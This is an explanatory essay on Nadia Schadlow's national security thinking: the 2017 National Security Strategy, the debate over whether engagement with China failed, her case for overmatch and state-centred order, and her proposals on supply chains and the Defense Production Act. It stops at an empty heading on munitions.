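# Nadia Schadlow on technology, industry and great-power competition

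## Schadlow's career and the 2017 National Security Strategy

Nadia Schadlow is an American national security scholar and former White House official. She led the drafting of the National Security Strategy (NSS) that the first Trump administration published in December 2017. A US administration uses an NSS to set out its main security aims and how it plans to pursue them. In the 2017 edition, the administration described relations with China and Russia as a long contest in which trade, research and technology mattered alongside military strength. Schadlow has developed that view since 2018 as a senior fellow at the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank in Washington, where she writes on supply chains, industry and defense.

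Schadlow began her career in the Defense Department, working on the Soviet Union and newly independent Ukraine. She later became a senior program officer at the Smith Richardson Foundation, which funds research on public policy, and helped it choose strategic questions to support. In March 2017 H. R. McMaster, then the national security advisor and a longtime colleague, brought her onto the staff of the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates foreign and defense policy.

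The NSS came out on December 18, 2017, the date of Trump's letter sending it to Congress (Trump, 2017). Schadlow became deputy national security advisor for strategy the following month and left in April 2018, after John Bolton replaced McMaster. Short biographies often blur this order. The Hudson Institute's *Nadia Schadlow* page, for instance, places the drafting within her time as deputy, but she did the work earlier, as a member of the staff. *Policy Roundtable*, a discussion of the new strategy, credits McMaster's staff and singles out Schadlow and Seth Center.

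### What an NSS does

Congress has required a national security strategy every year since the Goldwater-Nichols Act of 1986. Schadlow told Federal Newswire that she disagrees with the yearly rule because a new strategy each year would imply that the last one was flawed. Presidents have mostly ignored the rule. *Understanding National Security Strategies Through Time* (2023) counts 19 unclassified strategies since 1987, including seven from Bill Clinton and only one from Trump's first term.

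Agencies are supposed to base their budgets, directives and policies on the NSS, as the analyst Micah Zenko explained in a *Foreign Policy* article quoted in *Ruminations 76* (2017). The article's headline advised readers to ignore the 2017 strategy. The wording of an NSS is deliberately general. For example, according to an interview in Statecraft, the phrase "more capacity" signals that the military should grow, and later documents supply the specifics. An NSS does not spend money or change the law, so its effect depends on what officials and Congress do with it.

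### The 2017 text

The White House's *National Security Strategy of the United States of America* (2017) has four parts, which the drafters called pillars:

- protecting the American people, the homeland and the American way of life;
- promoting American prosperity;
- preserving peace through strength;
- advancing American influence.

The prosperity pillar opens with Trump's line that "economic security is national security." The reasoning is that a growing, inventive economy pays for the military and gives the country influence abroad. A rival can therefore weaken the United States without using military force, by subsidizing its own industries, forcing foreign companies to hand over technology, or stealing designs.

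The 2017 National Security Strategy introduced the term "national security innovation base", which it defined as the American network of knowledge, capabilities and people that turns ideas into innovations and discoveries into successful products and companies. The network includes universities, the government's national laboratories and private firms. This definition is much wider than the older idea of a defense industrial base, meaning the companies, workers and suppliers that make weapons. The strategy justified the wider definition on the grounds that technologies found in most weapon systems often start in ordinary businesses and universities. But a definition that includes most of American science and much of American business gives officials little help in deciding what to protect first.

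The White House proposed four kinds of protection. The government would monitor rivals' actions and unfair trends in industry, and share what it learned with companies and universities. It would counter intellectual property theft through counterintelligence, law enforcement and a stronger Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments for security risks. It would review visa procedures and consider restrictions on science and engineering students from designated countries. And it would protect data itself as well as the networks that carry it.

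The drafters knew that some of these measures conflicted. They wanted tighter visas while "acknowledging the importance of recruiting the most advanced technical workforce", and stricter investment review while still welcoming investors. They also conceded that rivals gained much of their access through "largely legitimate, legal transfers and relationships", which better policing of theft would not stop.

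The 2017 National Security Strategy mentions artificial intelligence only briefly and sets out no program for it. It lists AI with encryption, gene editing and advanced computing among the emerging technologies that the government should prioritize, and notes that the field is moving quickly, "from self-driving cars to autonomous weapons". The other references are in a passage on information, which warns that competitors will use AI to combine personal and commercial data with intelligence, and says that China uses it to rate its citizens' loyalty.

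### The case against engagement

Underneath the individual measures is an argument about the previous two decades of American policy. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. US policymakers assumed that engaging rivals, and including them in international institutions and global commerce, would make them benign and trustworthy.
2. For the most part, the rivals did not become so.
3. The United States should therefore treat them as long-term competitors in politics and economics as well as in military affairs.

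The 2017 National Security Strategy used the phrase "great power competition" for rivalry among the strongest states. It called China and Russia "revisionist powers", meaning states that want to change the international order in their favor. It left some room for diplomacy, saying that the two countries' intentions were "not necessarily fixed" and that competition need not lead to conflict.

Schadlow defended the argument under her own name in a 2020 *Foreign Affairs* essay, *The End of American Illusion*. She wrote that American policymakers since the Cold War had seen the world as they wished it to be, and that Trump, who came from outside the foreign policy profession, did not share their illusions and had begun "long-overdue corrections". The next year she adapted the essay for an Army journal as *Charting a Different Course* (Schadlow, 2021). In it she traces China's admission to the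 World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2001 to a belief that countries were converging on liberal democracy, and quotes Clinton's prediction that the opening would have "a profound impact on human rights and political liberty".

In her account, China's leaders never meant to converge. They held down the exchange rate, favored state-owned companies and set up regulatory barriers against foreign ones, then used the proceeds of trade to build up the military and secure the Communist Party's rule. Officials under George W. Bush and Barack Obama worried about this but still believed in engagement. Schadlow sees a similar mistake in optimism about digital technology. Clinton had expected liberty to spread "by cell phone and cable modem", but China's government built a vast surveillance system, and Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, exported AI surveillance tools to 49 other countries.

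Schadlow's recommendations are more modest than the talk of illusions might suggest. She does not expect a final victory, and she thinks it would be a mistake to try to dictate how China governs itself. She wants the United States to keep harmful trends from accumulating and to maintain regional balances of power. She also argues that China should have to open its markets to keep its access to American ones, and she calls for public funding of research in AI, high-performance computing and synthetic biology.

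Schadlow writes that experts put the damage from forced technology transfer and intellectual property theft at over $1.2 trillion since 2013, but her footnote leads to an article from 2012, which cannot support an estimate for later years. Her figure averages roughly $170 billion a year, somewhat less than the "hundreds of billions" a year that the NSS gives without a source.

### Did engagement fail?

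By 2019 the belief that engagement had failed was common in Washington. A commentary in The Japan Times (2019) called it the standard narrative, in which trade was supposed to make China freer and had only made it richer. The most detailed challenge came in *The Failures of the ‘Failure of Engagement’ with China* by Alastair Iain Johnston (2019), a China specialist at Harvard. It names the 2017 NSS as an embodiment of this narrative, which it calls "ahistorical and simplistic".

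Johnston's evidence is what officials said at the time. Madeleine Albright, Clinton's secretary of state, told senators in 1997 that progress on human rights would be gradual at best and "by no means inevitable". Samuel Berger, the national security adviser, said the same year that commercial diplomacy was not an adequate human rights policy. Bush, as a candidate in 1999, qualified his hopes for democracy by saying "There are no guarantees". On Johnston's reading, these officials expected trade to liberalize Chinese society, but a liberal government would need outside pressure and a change of heart in the Communist Party, and in practice Washington gave it low priority. He thinks surveys of educated city dwellers largely bear out the expectation about society. MacroPolo (2019), which also used public sources from the Clinton years, agreed that engagement was no "abject failure", though it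 had not made Beijing a full partner.

The quotations show that officials hedged, but not that Schadlow invented the hope of political change in China. She can point to Clinton's words about the WTO, and Johnston himself quotes a 1997 remark in which Clinton compared China's future to the fall of the Berlin Wall and said, "I just think it's inevitable." Johnston generously reads this as a forecast of pressure on the regime rather than of democracy. Presidents probably presented political change as a likely benefit of a policy they pursued mainly for other reasons.

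That weakens some parts of the NSS more than others, because the document states its premise in two ways. The passage on China says that policy rested on a belief that integration "would liberalize China", and Johnston's history is direct evidence against that claim. The introduction says only that engagement was meant to produce "benign actors and trustworthy partners". This is a claim about conduct abroad, and a lack of political reform inside China neither proves nor refutes it.

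Johnston answers the claim about conduct separately. He argues that there is no single liberal order for China to accept or reject. China strongly supports the United Nations and the norm of sovereignty, moderately supports the trade rules, and opposes international norms on political rights. Johnston also examines six areas in which Clinton said in 1997 that engagement would draw China in. He finds that Chinese support has grown in all of them except human rights.

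His trade figures are less favorable to China than that score implies. China's tariffs had fallen a long way since the 1990s. But on an OECD index, its barriers to trade in services rose in ten sectors and fell in eight between 2014 and 2018, although most of the increases were small and the average declined somewhat. Clinton's list also left out the law of the sea, where Johnston calls China "an obvious outlier". Elbridge Colby and Wess Mitchell, who both served in the first Trump administration, weigh the record quite differently. In *The Age of Great-Power Competition* (2020), they argue that as China became central to world commerce it entrenched its discriminatory practices, and that it built up its military in order to dominate Asia.

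Critics of engagement tend to assume that the United States would be safer had it confronted China twenty years earlier. Johnston replies that it might have faced a China that was shut out of world markets, heavily militarized, and willing to help North Korea and Iran with nuclear weapons. Nobody can test either claim, but the policy of 2017 does not depend on the answer. An administration could reasonably decide to compete with China because of what China was doing by then, whatever earlier presidents had expected. The history matters more for deciding how much cooperation to keep, and Johnston worries that a caricature of past engagement will make future cooperation harder to imagine.

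### The president and his strategy

Other critics doubted that Trump believed in the document. The *New York Times*, in a report quoted by beSpacific, noted that the strategy was at odds with his often warm relations with the leaders of China and Russia. Asked whether the president had read it, his spokesman Michael Anton said, "I can't say that he has read every line and every word." But Anthony Cordesman, a defense analyst, wrote in CSIS's *Giving the New National Security Strategy the Attention It Deserves* that Trump had reviewed and altered the text in some depth, and that it did represent his views. Anton's and Cordesman's accounts could both be true, since a president can edit a long document without reading all of it.

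Trump's conduct over the whole term is harder to reconcile with the NSS, which calls allies "a great strength of the United States". The Lowy Institute's *The Point of No Return* (2020) describes a president who tried to overturn American support for alliances, free trade and democracy, and whose own officials, along with Congress, blunted the effort. On that account, the NSS was partly the officials' policy. Richard Haass, writing in the same issue of *Foreign Affairs* as Schadlow, did not think Trump had corrected any illusions. His *Present at the Disruption* (2020) argues that Trump inherited a valuable system and tried to repeal it without offering a substitute.

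About a year after publication, Schadlow answered that the strategy had "achieved the state of mattering". Some evidence supports this. Colby and Mitchell point to the 2018 National Defense Strategy, which made the same rivalry the Pentagon's main concern, and to budget requests that were slowly shifting toward submarines, long-range bombers and missiles. They also cite tariffs on Chinese goods and a 2018 law that offered poorer countries an alternative to Chinese loans. They admit that progress was "uneven and halting", and Colby, a Pentagon strategy official in 2017 and 2018, was partly assessing his own work. It is also unclear how much of this the NSS caused. *From Engagement to Rivalry* (2018), which shares the NSS's criticism of engagement, judged that a dramatic shift in relations with China was coming whoever won the 2016 election.

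### What later administrations kept

The Biden administration kept the focus on great-power rivalry, and its 2022 NSS again singled out China and Russia. According to The National Interest's *Engagement With China Has Not Failed*, Ely Ratner, a former Biden adviser, said in January 2019 that the Trump strategies "basically get the narrative right", and he and Kurt Campbell, another early critic of engagement, later held senior posts on China policy under Biden. The White House's fact sheet, *The Biden-Harris Administration’s National Security Strategy*, promised to "out-compete our strategic competitors" and to tackle shared challenges, including climate change, which the 2017 drafters had dropped from the list of threats.

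The larger break came from Trump himself. The December 2025 NSS does not single out China as the greatest challenge and treats relations with Beijing almost entirely as an economic matter. It omits China's political system and human rights record, and it does not present Russia as a threat. Its military priority is the Western Hemisphere, and its harshest criticism is of Europe. David Trachtenberg, a senior Pentagon official in Trump's first term, called it "a remarkable about face" in the title of his assessment, *Parsing the New National Security Strategy* (Trachtenberg 2026). Matthew MacKenzie of Americans for Prosperity, an advocacy group, also saw a stark departure but described it as a turn toward realism. MacKenzie (2026), in *2025 National Security Strategy*, stresses how narrowly the new text defines American interests.

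The economic and technological side of the 2017 strategy survived better. The 2025 strategy called for American economic independence and for reciprocal trade with China, limited to non-sensitive goods. It also called for American technology and standards to lead the world, particularly in AI, biotechnology and quantum computing. It kept the aim of deterring a war over Taiwan, ideally through overmatch, a military term for capabilities great enough to ensure lopsided victories.

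Schadlow had no part in writing the new document. In an interview on the Hudson Institute's website she called it "a good strategy" and said the Treasury, Commerce, Defense and State departments could all support it. Its policy of not pressing other countries for democratic change fits her 2021 warning against trying to dictate how China governs itself. But the document barely mentions Russia as a rival, which is much harder to reconcile with what she wrote in 2017.

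## Her case for large advantages over rivals and for acting through nation-states

In October 2024, fourteen months before the 2025 strategy came out, Schadlow proposed a strategy for a second Trump term in the *Foreign Affairs* essay *How America Can Regain Its Edge in Great Power Competition*. She argued that competing with rivals was no longer enough and that the United States needed overmatch. Her February 2026 *Foreign Affairs* essay, *The Globalist Delusion*, addressed whether countries should act mainly through global institutions or on their own authority.

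### From competition to overmatch

A military with overmatch is strong enough to win lopsided victories. It can seize the initiative, keep its freedom of action and leave the enemy able only to react. Schadlow extends the idea beyond the battlefield, writing that the United States should seek "sizable advantages in military power, political influence, and economic strength" over its adversaries.

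In 2017 the claim that great powers were competing was still fairly new in Washington. By 2024 most of the foreign policy community accepted it, but Schadlow thought the American position had grown more dangerous. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were cooperating more closely and arming quickly. Russia and Iran were already involved in regional wars, which she feared could be "a prelude to a wider war". She called the American response "lethargic", citing Cold War-era export controls that still slowed arms sales to allies. Because the idea of competition does not specify how strong the country has to be, she proposes overmatch, a large advantage over rivals, as the standard.

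A large advantage is easiest to define in combat, where one side's gain is the other's loss. The United States and China can both grow richer from trade, and it is not obvious what a lopsided economic victory would look like. Schadlow partly addresses this by tying the economy to war. She says the country must be able to replace troops, equipment and munitions fast enough to prevail in a long conflict. Her standard for political influence is looser. She wants the United States to have "more and better friends" than its adversaries, but a government may not learn how good its friends are until it asks them to fight or to give up valuable trade.

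### Forces and allies

Schadlow says American defense planning essentially assumes a single major conflict. She wants forces that can sustain campaigns in several theaters, and a credible willingness to use them. If the United States can fight only one large war, she reasons, a second rival may see an opportunity once the first war has begun. She also quotes a bipartisan report's warning that China's military was on course to become "a peer, if not superior, military competitor of the United States".

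To pay for these forces, she proposes a defense program similar in scale to Ronald Reagan's buildup in the last decade of the Cold War. Trump would have to explain the need for it to the public and win support from both parties in Congress. Schadlow does not estimate the program's cost or say whether higher taxes, borrowing or cuts elsewhere should pay for it.

Schadlow favors asymmetric weapons, which get around an enemy's strengths instead of copying them, as Ukraine's drones have done against Russian tanks and warships. In a war over Taiwan, China would be fighting close to home and with more weapons. She thinks long-range antiship missiles and intermediate-range cruise and ballistic missiles could undercut both advantages. She also hopes better technology and tactics would make China less likely to overwhelm American forces at the start.

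Schadlow wants allies to take on much of the defense burden. The countries nearest a potential conflict would respond first, while the United States would send reinforcements and supply specialized capabilities. She also wants allied forces to get better at fighting together, which will be difficult in Europe, where manufacturers produce some 172 different weapons platforms. In diplomacy, she prefers bilateral deals and small coalitions to large multilateral negotiations because she expects them to work faster and thinks Washington can hold its partners to the terms more easily.

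### Is overmatch different from primacy?

Schadlow says that overmatch does not aim at primacy. "That era has passed," she writes, because other countries' military strength has grown and American relative power has declined. But primacy ordinarily means being clearly the most powerful state. China is the strongest of America's rivals, so a United States with sizable advantages over China in all three kinds of power would be well ahead of every other country too, and would therefore have primacy.

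Schadlow concedes that the United States will struggle to achieve overwhelming capabilities in every theater, and she expects allies to provide part of the strength. The advantage might therefore belong to a coalition and exist only in certain regions. Antiship missiles, for example, could defeat an invasion of Taiwan without giving the US Navy control of the waters around China. On this reading, overmatch means enough strength to defeat an attack in a particular place.

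That aim is more realistic than primacy, but less ambitious than Schadlow's wording suggests, because it does not require advantages in every kind of power. An administration would still have to decide which places matter most, and she does not rank them.

### The limits on money and forces

The columnist Jason Willick had addressed that choice a few weeks earlier in *Competition and Constraint*, a paper for the Marathon Initiative, a research group that studies great-power competition. Willick (2024) argues that the United States faces a hostile power in each of Europe, the Middle East and East Asia, and lacks the money and forces to overmatch all of them at once. He drew on long conversations with Schadlow, Colby, Mitchell and the scholar Jakub Grygiel, but the conclusions are his alone.

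The budget is his first concern. In 2024 the federal deficit was about $1.9 trillion, and government debt was 99 percent of GDP and projected to reach 122 percent within a decade. Interest rates on that debt had doubled in five years. Defense made up about 13 percent of federal spending, compared with a Cold War average of 40 percent. That comparison overstates the military decline, since much of the change came from growth in social programs, but those programs also leave less money for any buildup.

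More money would not quickly produce more weapons. The Army reportedly had 14 Patriot missile-defense batteries, and manufacturers were making about 46 Patriot missiles a month. Ukraine and American allies in the Middle East wanted Patriots, which would also be critical to defending Taiwan, Japan and the Philippines in a war with China. The Navy had used over $1 billion worth of munitions responding to nearly 200 attacks by the Houthis, an Iran-backed militia in Yemen, and the attacks were continuing.

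Willick describes three ways to manage the shortage, which an administration could combine:

- **Sequencing:** dealing with threats one after another, for instance by helping Ukraine set Russia back before turning to the Pacific.
- **Prioritization:** concentrating on the most serious threat, most likely China, and accepting more risk elsewhere.
- **Ramp-up:** rapidly building more military power.

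Schadlow's program is a ramp-up, which Willick calls the most "superficially attractive" of the three. Defense spending has ramped up before, from 2.9 percent of GDP in 2001 to 4.6 percent by 2009. But in 2024 Willick saw no political prospect of a comparable increase, and he estimated that the 5 percent some people proposed would cost hundreds of billions of dollars more every year. Even with that money, weapons production would take years to expand.

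Willick's paper also offers some of the best support for Schadlow's position, because he finds serious faults in the other two approaches. Sequencing fails if crises come at the same time. Prioritization fails if the crisis comes outside the priority theater, and rivals who see Washington neglecting one commitment may test the rest, which he compares to a run on a bank. These risks make forces for several theaters valuable. But a buildup that takes years does not help a president decide where to send Patriots this month, and Willick sensibly treats ramp-up as a supplement to choosing rather than a substitute for it.

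Schadlow's plan for allies to respond first would ease the shortage more in Europe than in Asia, where the United States faces its strongest rival, China. Europe is rich enough to defend itself with less American help, though Willick warns that the change will take time. In Asia, China can concentrate its forces while the United States spreads its own across the world, and Willick doubts that China's neighbors could balance its power by themselves. If Taiwan had to hold out until reinforcements crossed the Pacific, they might come too late.

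### The global-first approach

In her 2026 essay, Schadlow describes a clash between two "operating systems" for international order. Supporters of the first, which she calls "global first", believe that countries can address the most pressing problems only through global institutions and multilateral rules. Supporters of the second, including Schadlow, hold that the nation-state is still the foundation of legitimate authority and that results depend on what individual states decide and can do.

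Her central argument is that only states cause problems, suffer from them and have the means to solve them. Their industries pollute, their citizens bear the harm, and their governments have the revenue, infrastructure and services to respond. She concludes that only states acting in their own interests can fix what global institutions have failed to fix. She compares talk of "global" problems to the passive voice, because both hide who is responsible, and argues that such talk also leads to layers of meetings and procedures that slow governments down.

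She cites several failures. Greenhouse gas emissions are still rising after decades of negotiation, and no major economy is on track to meet the targets of the 2015 Paris climate agreement. More people are displaced than ever before, and wars are more frequent and longer than at any point since the Cold War ended. The world's health institutions coped poorly with COVID-19. Her last example is China's rise inside the global order, which she had already used in her case against engagement.

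Schadlow traces the approach to the League of Nations, which Woodrow Wilson hoped would preserve peace by having states yield some freedom of action to a common council. The League failed to prevent the Second World War, and she doubts that American membership would have saved the League. After 1945 the United States led the creation of the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund and a new trade system. Over time, member states gave up some sovereignty, for example by letting the WTO judge trade disputes and authorize retaliatory tariffs.

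### Would states do better separately?

The failures Schadlow lists are real, but they do not show that states acting separately would have done better. To show that, she would need cases in which governments solved similar problems without common rules, or evidence that the institutions made matters worse. Slow negotiations are some evidence that they did, but the delay has to be weighed against whatever the negotiations achieved.

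Climate policy is an awkward example for her because each government sets its own target under the Paris agreement, so missed targets are failures of states as well as of a global process. *Global Climate Policy Durability Amid American Backtracking* (2026), an article on cooling chemicals, is as critical of the global record as Schadlow is, describing the "meager achievements" of Paris and the collapse of the earlier Kyoto Protocol. But it adds that many national climate policies have also struggled to cut emissions significantly, even when they lasted politically.

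A deeper difficulty with relying on states is that the one that causes a problem, the one that suffers most from it and the one that can afford to fix it are often different countries. Suppose ten identical countries can each cut a ton of pollution for $50, and each ton does $100 of damage, spread equally among them. A country that cuts alone pays $50 and saves itself only $10, so it has no selfish reason to act. If all ten cut, each pays $50 and avoids $100 of damage, so every country gains from an agreement if it can trust the others to keep it. National interest is therefore a reason to want common rules, and someone who accepts all of Schadlow's points about where power lies can still favor such rules.

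Philip Gordon made the opposing case in *Don't Give Up on Global Order* (2026), published in the same magazine that June. He disputes the growing belief that the postwar order of alliances, multilateral institutions and relatively open trade is dead, and argues that America depends on this order and can restore it.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, a treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation, is the hardest case for Schadlow's argument. Carnegie Council's *Repairing the Shattered Sky* reports that 197 countries joined and have phased out 98 percent of ozone-depleting substances. IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* gives an estimate that the protocol and the 1985 convention before it will prevent 443 million cases of skin cancer by 2100 in the United States alone. Rockström, González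 and Zaelke (2025), in *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path*, call the ozone layer the only planetary system that people have endangered and then begun to restore.

Much of this history fits Schadlow's view. Governments acted partly out of self-interest. According to Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019), the industrialized countries that emitted most of the chemicals were also the likely future victims, because they lay closest to the growing ozone holes, and they began their phase-outs before the protocol started an international one. Rockström and his coauthors also credit scientists, consumer boycotts and technical innovation. The Carnegie Council discussion concludes that a committed United States matters more for climate policy than a perfect treaty, a lesson Schadlow could accept.

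But the industrialized countries could not solve the problem alone. According to Legal Planet, the agreement was still necessary because countries at lower latitudes had less to fear from the ozone holes. Rich countries paid into a shared fund that helped poorer ones obtain new technology and complete their own phase-outs. The parties started with modest goals, then moved to a full phase-out of a larger group of chemicals once they saw that the first goals were achievable. They worked out the details at annual meetings of the kind that Schadlow blames for delay, but the Carnegie Council discussion describes these meetings as "where the real magic happened".

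So global rules can solve a problem that the most willing states could not solve on their own. This counts against her claim that only states pursuing their own interests can succeed, if she means states acting without binding common rules. If she means only that governments must do the work and will do it when it serves them, the protocol supports her claim, but most defenders of global institutions would agree with it too. Policy Magazine's *The False Choice Behind Values-Based Realism*, which criticizes other advocates of flexible coalitions, says that effective multilateralism is not an alternative to pursuing the national interest.

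The Montreal Protocol has helped with part of the climate problem. Governments amended it at Kigali in 2016 to cover cooling chemicals that warm the planet, and Zaelke (2026), in *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World Twice and Could Do It*, cites the results as evidence that quick action on short-lived pollutants is possible. But the ozone case does not show that a similar treaty would work for carbon dioxide, where the interests of emitters and victims diverge much more.

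### Cooperation without global rules

In *The limits of global governance*, a companion essay addressed to Europeans in the online magazine Engelsberg Ideas, Schadlow says a state-centered approach "does not abandon multilateral institutions". She argues that they are good at bringing governments together, sharing information and helping them coordinate, but that lasting results depend on what each country can do at home. This is more persuasive than the claim that only self-interested states can solve problems, but it is also a partial concession, because coordination did much to make the ozone treaty work.

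The second Trump administration has not fully followed her theory either. Schadlow presents Trump's withdrawal from dozens of international organizations as part of a wider rejection of global-first thinking. But Romero and Patrick (2026), in *Retreat, Rebel, Replace, or Reform?*, find a more mixed record that varies by institution and issue.

Her model for cooperation is NATO, whose members commit to collective defense but control their own forces and decide how to use them. This helps explain why, in 2024, she asked Europeans to build stronger national forces that can fight alongside American ones, without handing authority over them to a supranational body.

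Her demands on trade are harder to reconcile with this respect for national decisions. In the 2024 essay she complained that some European allies were looking for a middle way between the United States and their economic ties with China and Russia, and she wanted Washington to "push back". Yet a European government that keeps trading with China may be acting on its own view of the national interest, as she recommends in 2026. Washington can still try to change that view with pressure or better offers. If it wants a united front against China's trade practices, it will also need commitments that members keep even when their short-term interests favor breaking them.

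## Dependence on Chinese supplies and government support for industry

Schadlow wants a united front on trade partly because she worries about where American weapons makers get their materials. In her 2024 *Foreign Affairs* essay, she urged Washington to "strive for greater economic sovereignty". A country has economic sovereignty if it can make or reliably obtain what it needs without depending on unfriendly states. The United States could still buy minerals from Australia, for instance, an ally with little reason to cut off the supply.

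### From cheap imports to fewer weapons

Her argument has three steps:

1. Chinese companies, often with subsidies, flood American markets with cheap goods in strategic industries. American producers lose sales and cut jobs.
2. The companies that make American weapons come to rely on Chinese materials and parts.
3. Beijing can then limit what the United States is able to make in a war.

These steps do not apply equally to everything on her list of strategic goods, which includes steel, semiconductors, port cranes, solar cells and medical products. Cheap Chinese steel can put American steelworkers out of work, but friendly countries make steel too, so the Navy could still buy it in a war. A cutoff is most dangerous when buyers cannot find or build another source before their stocks run out.

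Her main example, rare-earth permanent magnets, fits this description well. Rare earths are a group of metals, some of which are used to make small, very strong magnets for motors and guidance systems. Schadlow writes that China produces over 90 percent of these magnets and that an Arleigh Burke-class destroyer requires nearly 5,200 pounds of rare-earth material. That material includes more than magnets, so the 90 percent figure does not apply to all of it.

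Other specialists broadly agree about China's share. At *Chokeholds and Choices*, a Hudson Institute panel on supply chains in September 2025, the former Biden official Rush Doshi put it at 75 to 90 percent for a group of products that included magnets, drug ingredients and drones. Schadlow's figure is at the top of that range or slightly above it.

The destroyer figure is also less alarming than it sounds. It comes to about 2.4 metric tons in a ship that displaces roughly 9,000, and the Pentagon could stockpile amounts like that. Keeping an American magnet factory in business would be harder, because military orders are small and commercial customers can buy cheaper magnets from China.

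Events in 2025 supported the third step of her argument. China restricted exports of rare-earth magnets during a trade war, then agreed to resume them as Washington lifted some controls on technology exports. Gerard DiPippo, a China specialist at RAND, told the panel that China had arguably fought the United States "to a draw". Beijing can use magnets as leverage in peacetime. If a war cut off the supply, how long American factories could keep making weapons would depend on their stocks and how fast they found substitutes.

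Schadlow overstated the problem at the same event when she said the United States depended on China for "most of our defense inputs". The supply-chain company Altana analyzed 6.6 million transactions involving 609 defense contractors. Schadlow and Dressler report in *New Initiatives at the DoW's Office of Industrial Base Growth* that Altana found 267,338 imports in 2024, about 4 percent of the total, in which Chinese companies on a Pentagon blacklist appeared at least three layers down the supply chain. The analysis leaves out Chinese suppliers that are not on the list, so the full share must be higher, but the figure does not support "most". Her argument does not depend on the claim, since one missing part can stop a missile from leaving the factory.

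### Tariffs, permits and energy

Schadlow would put tariffs on imports in key sectors, such as advanced batteries. She expects the tariffs to offset Chinese subsidies and encourage companies to move their investments from China to the United States or its partners. She says tariffs are not enough, because American factories also have to compete on cost. She therefore wants to speed up the environmental and other reviews that add years to the opening of new facilities, and to offer tax incentives for exports. She also wants bilateral trade deals with countries that have something the United States needs, such as Australia's minerals, Arab states' capital, or the skilled workers of India and Israel.

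The tariffs Schadlow favors could work against her aim of lowering costs. A tariff on steel helps steelmakers but makes steel more expensive for shipyards and carmakers. Tariffs also protect American companies only at home. Doshi argued that American manufacturing cannot survive without sales abroad, where US tariffs don't keep out Chinese competitors. He wants the United States and its allies to build a protected market together. Schadlow agreed that the allies' combined scale was necessary but worried about the added complexity, since the United States was already, in her words, "having trouble pulling this together ourselves".

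Schadlow sees a harmful cycle in how the United States and Europe are replacing oil with solar, wind and battery products bought mostly from China. These purchases help Chinese companies grow and improve their technology, which makes later buyers even more dependent on them. She would instead rely mainly on oil and gas while Western clean-energy industries develop. The United States is well placed to do this because it became the largest producer of natural gas in 2011 and of oil in 2018. She also expects a Trump administration to approve new kinds of nuclear plants.

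This would reduce American purchases from China but might not slow Chinese companies much. DiPippo estimated that 70 to 75 percent of China's manufacturing output stays in China. If the share is at all similar for clean energy, Chinese producers could keep growing without American customers. Western producers would need customers too. Electric cars and wind turbines use rare-earth magnets, so a policy that slows their adoption in the United States would take business away from the American magnet factories Schadlow wants.

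### How the Defense Production Act works

Schadlow's most detailed proposals concern the Defense Production Act (DPA), a Korean War-era law that lets the government put defense orders first and pay companies to expand production. *Rebooting the Defense Production Act* (Schadlow, 2025) reviewed the law's history as the Senate prepared to consider renewing it. Congress passed the law in 1950 with seven parts, called titles, three of which were still in effect when she wrote.

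| Title | What it allows or allowed the government to do | Status in September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| I | Make companies accept defense orders and fill them first; allocate scarce materials | In effect |
| II | Requisition private property for defense | Expired in 1953 |
| III | Use loans, loan guarantees, purchases and purchase commitments to expand production | In effect |
| IV | Set ceilings on prices and wages | Expired in 1953 |
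| V | Impose settlements in some labor disputes | Expired in 1953 |
| VI | Control consumer and real estate credit | Expired in 1953 |
| VII | Survey industries, make voluntary agreements with companies and keep a reserve of outside experts | In effect |

The Pentagon uses Title I routinely and issued more than two million priority contracts from 2018 to 2024. In 2007, Defense Secretary Robert Gates used it to give the highest priority rating to armored vehicles that could survive roadside bombs in Iraq, so their makers got steel before other customers did. Title I changes who gets steel first but does not increase the supply.

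Title III is meant to increase the supply. Suppose an American company could make magnets for $100 a kilogram while Chinese producers charged $70. A bank would hesitate to finance its factory. A loan guarantee would help, because the government would repay the bank if the company failed, but the company would still have no customers. With a purchase commitment, the government would promise to buy a certain amount at a price that covers the cost, so the company could build the factory even if Chinese producers cut their prices further.

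### Schadlow's diagnosis and recommendations

Officials have seldom used these tools. According to the Hudson Institute memo, all 28 Title III awards in a snapshot of fiscal year 2025 were grants. A congressman counted one direct loan and no loan guarantees from 2018 to 2024. The main exception was Operation Warp Speed, the COVID-19 vaccine program, which used purchase commitments to persuade companies to build factories before regulators had approved their vaccines. Schadlow thinks a grant can help one company at one moment but does little to attract private investors.

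She also found no comprehensive assessment of what the DPA had done for the defense industrial base, although Congress gave the DPA fund about $952 million in fiscal years 2010 to 2019 and at least $4.4 billion in the next six years. Management was also poor. The offices in charge were short of technical experts, and at one point in 2025 they had committed only about 18 percent of the $2 billion available.

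She makes six recommendations:

1. Congress should tighten the law's definition of national defense, with a narrow exception for emergencies. Each project should either add production that the military needs or protect a supply whose loss would harm it in a war.
2. The Pentagon should use purchase commitments and its other neglected tools. Its newer Office of Strategic Capital can handle most of the loans.
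3. The Pentagon should write a plan for each key industry, such as shipbuilding or critical minerals, that covers expected orders, bottlenecks, permits and every available source of money.
4. Officials should assess the past decade of spending and publish results on a public dashboard that counts things like motors, ship hulls and skilled workers.
5. Agencies should set deadlines for decisions, explain rejections clearly and keep a small team of contracting officers for busy periods.
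6. A board, perhaps led by the Pentagon and the White House budget office, should set priorities. Schadlow sees no good reason for the Federal Emergency Management Agency to keep its coordinating role.

The fourth recommendation is especially sensible because existing evidence cannot show whether the DPA has failed. Schadlow infers from today's problems in shipbuilding, microchips and minerals that the act has not built lasting capacity. But agencies made 222 Title III investments worth about $3.2 billion from 2018 to 2024, an average of about $14 million each. Individual projects on that scale could have succeeded even if whole industries remained in trouble.

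Her first recommendation relies on a weaker reading of history. She writes that the original law defined national defense "quite clearly" and that Congress and presidents later stretched it to cover energy, emergency preparedness and homeland security. But the original definition, which she quotes elsewhere in the memo, was already loose. It covered the work of any agency "directly or indirectly concerned with the national defense", so Congress would have to write a stricter definition than the one in the 1950 text.

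More use of purchase commitments would also take more money. At the panel, Schadlow said that the legal authority already existed. Doshi agreed but recalled that Congress had refused the Biden administration's request for $2 billion for rare-earth purchase commitments. Officials may fall back on grants partly because Congress will not fund the alternatives.

### The munitions shortage

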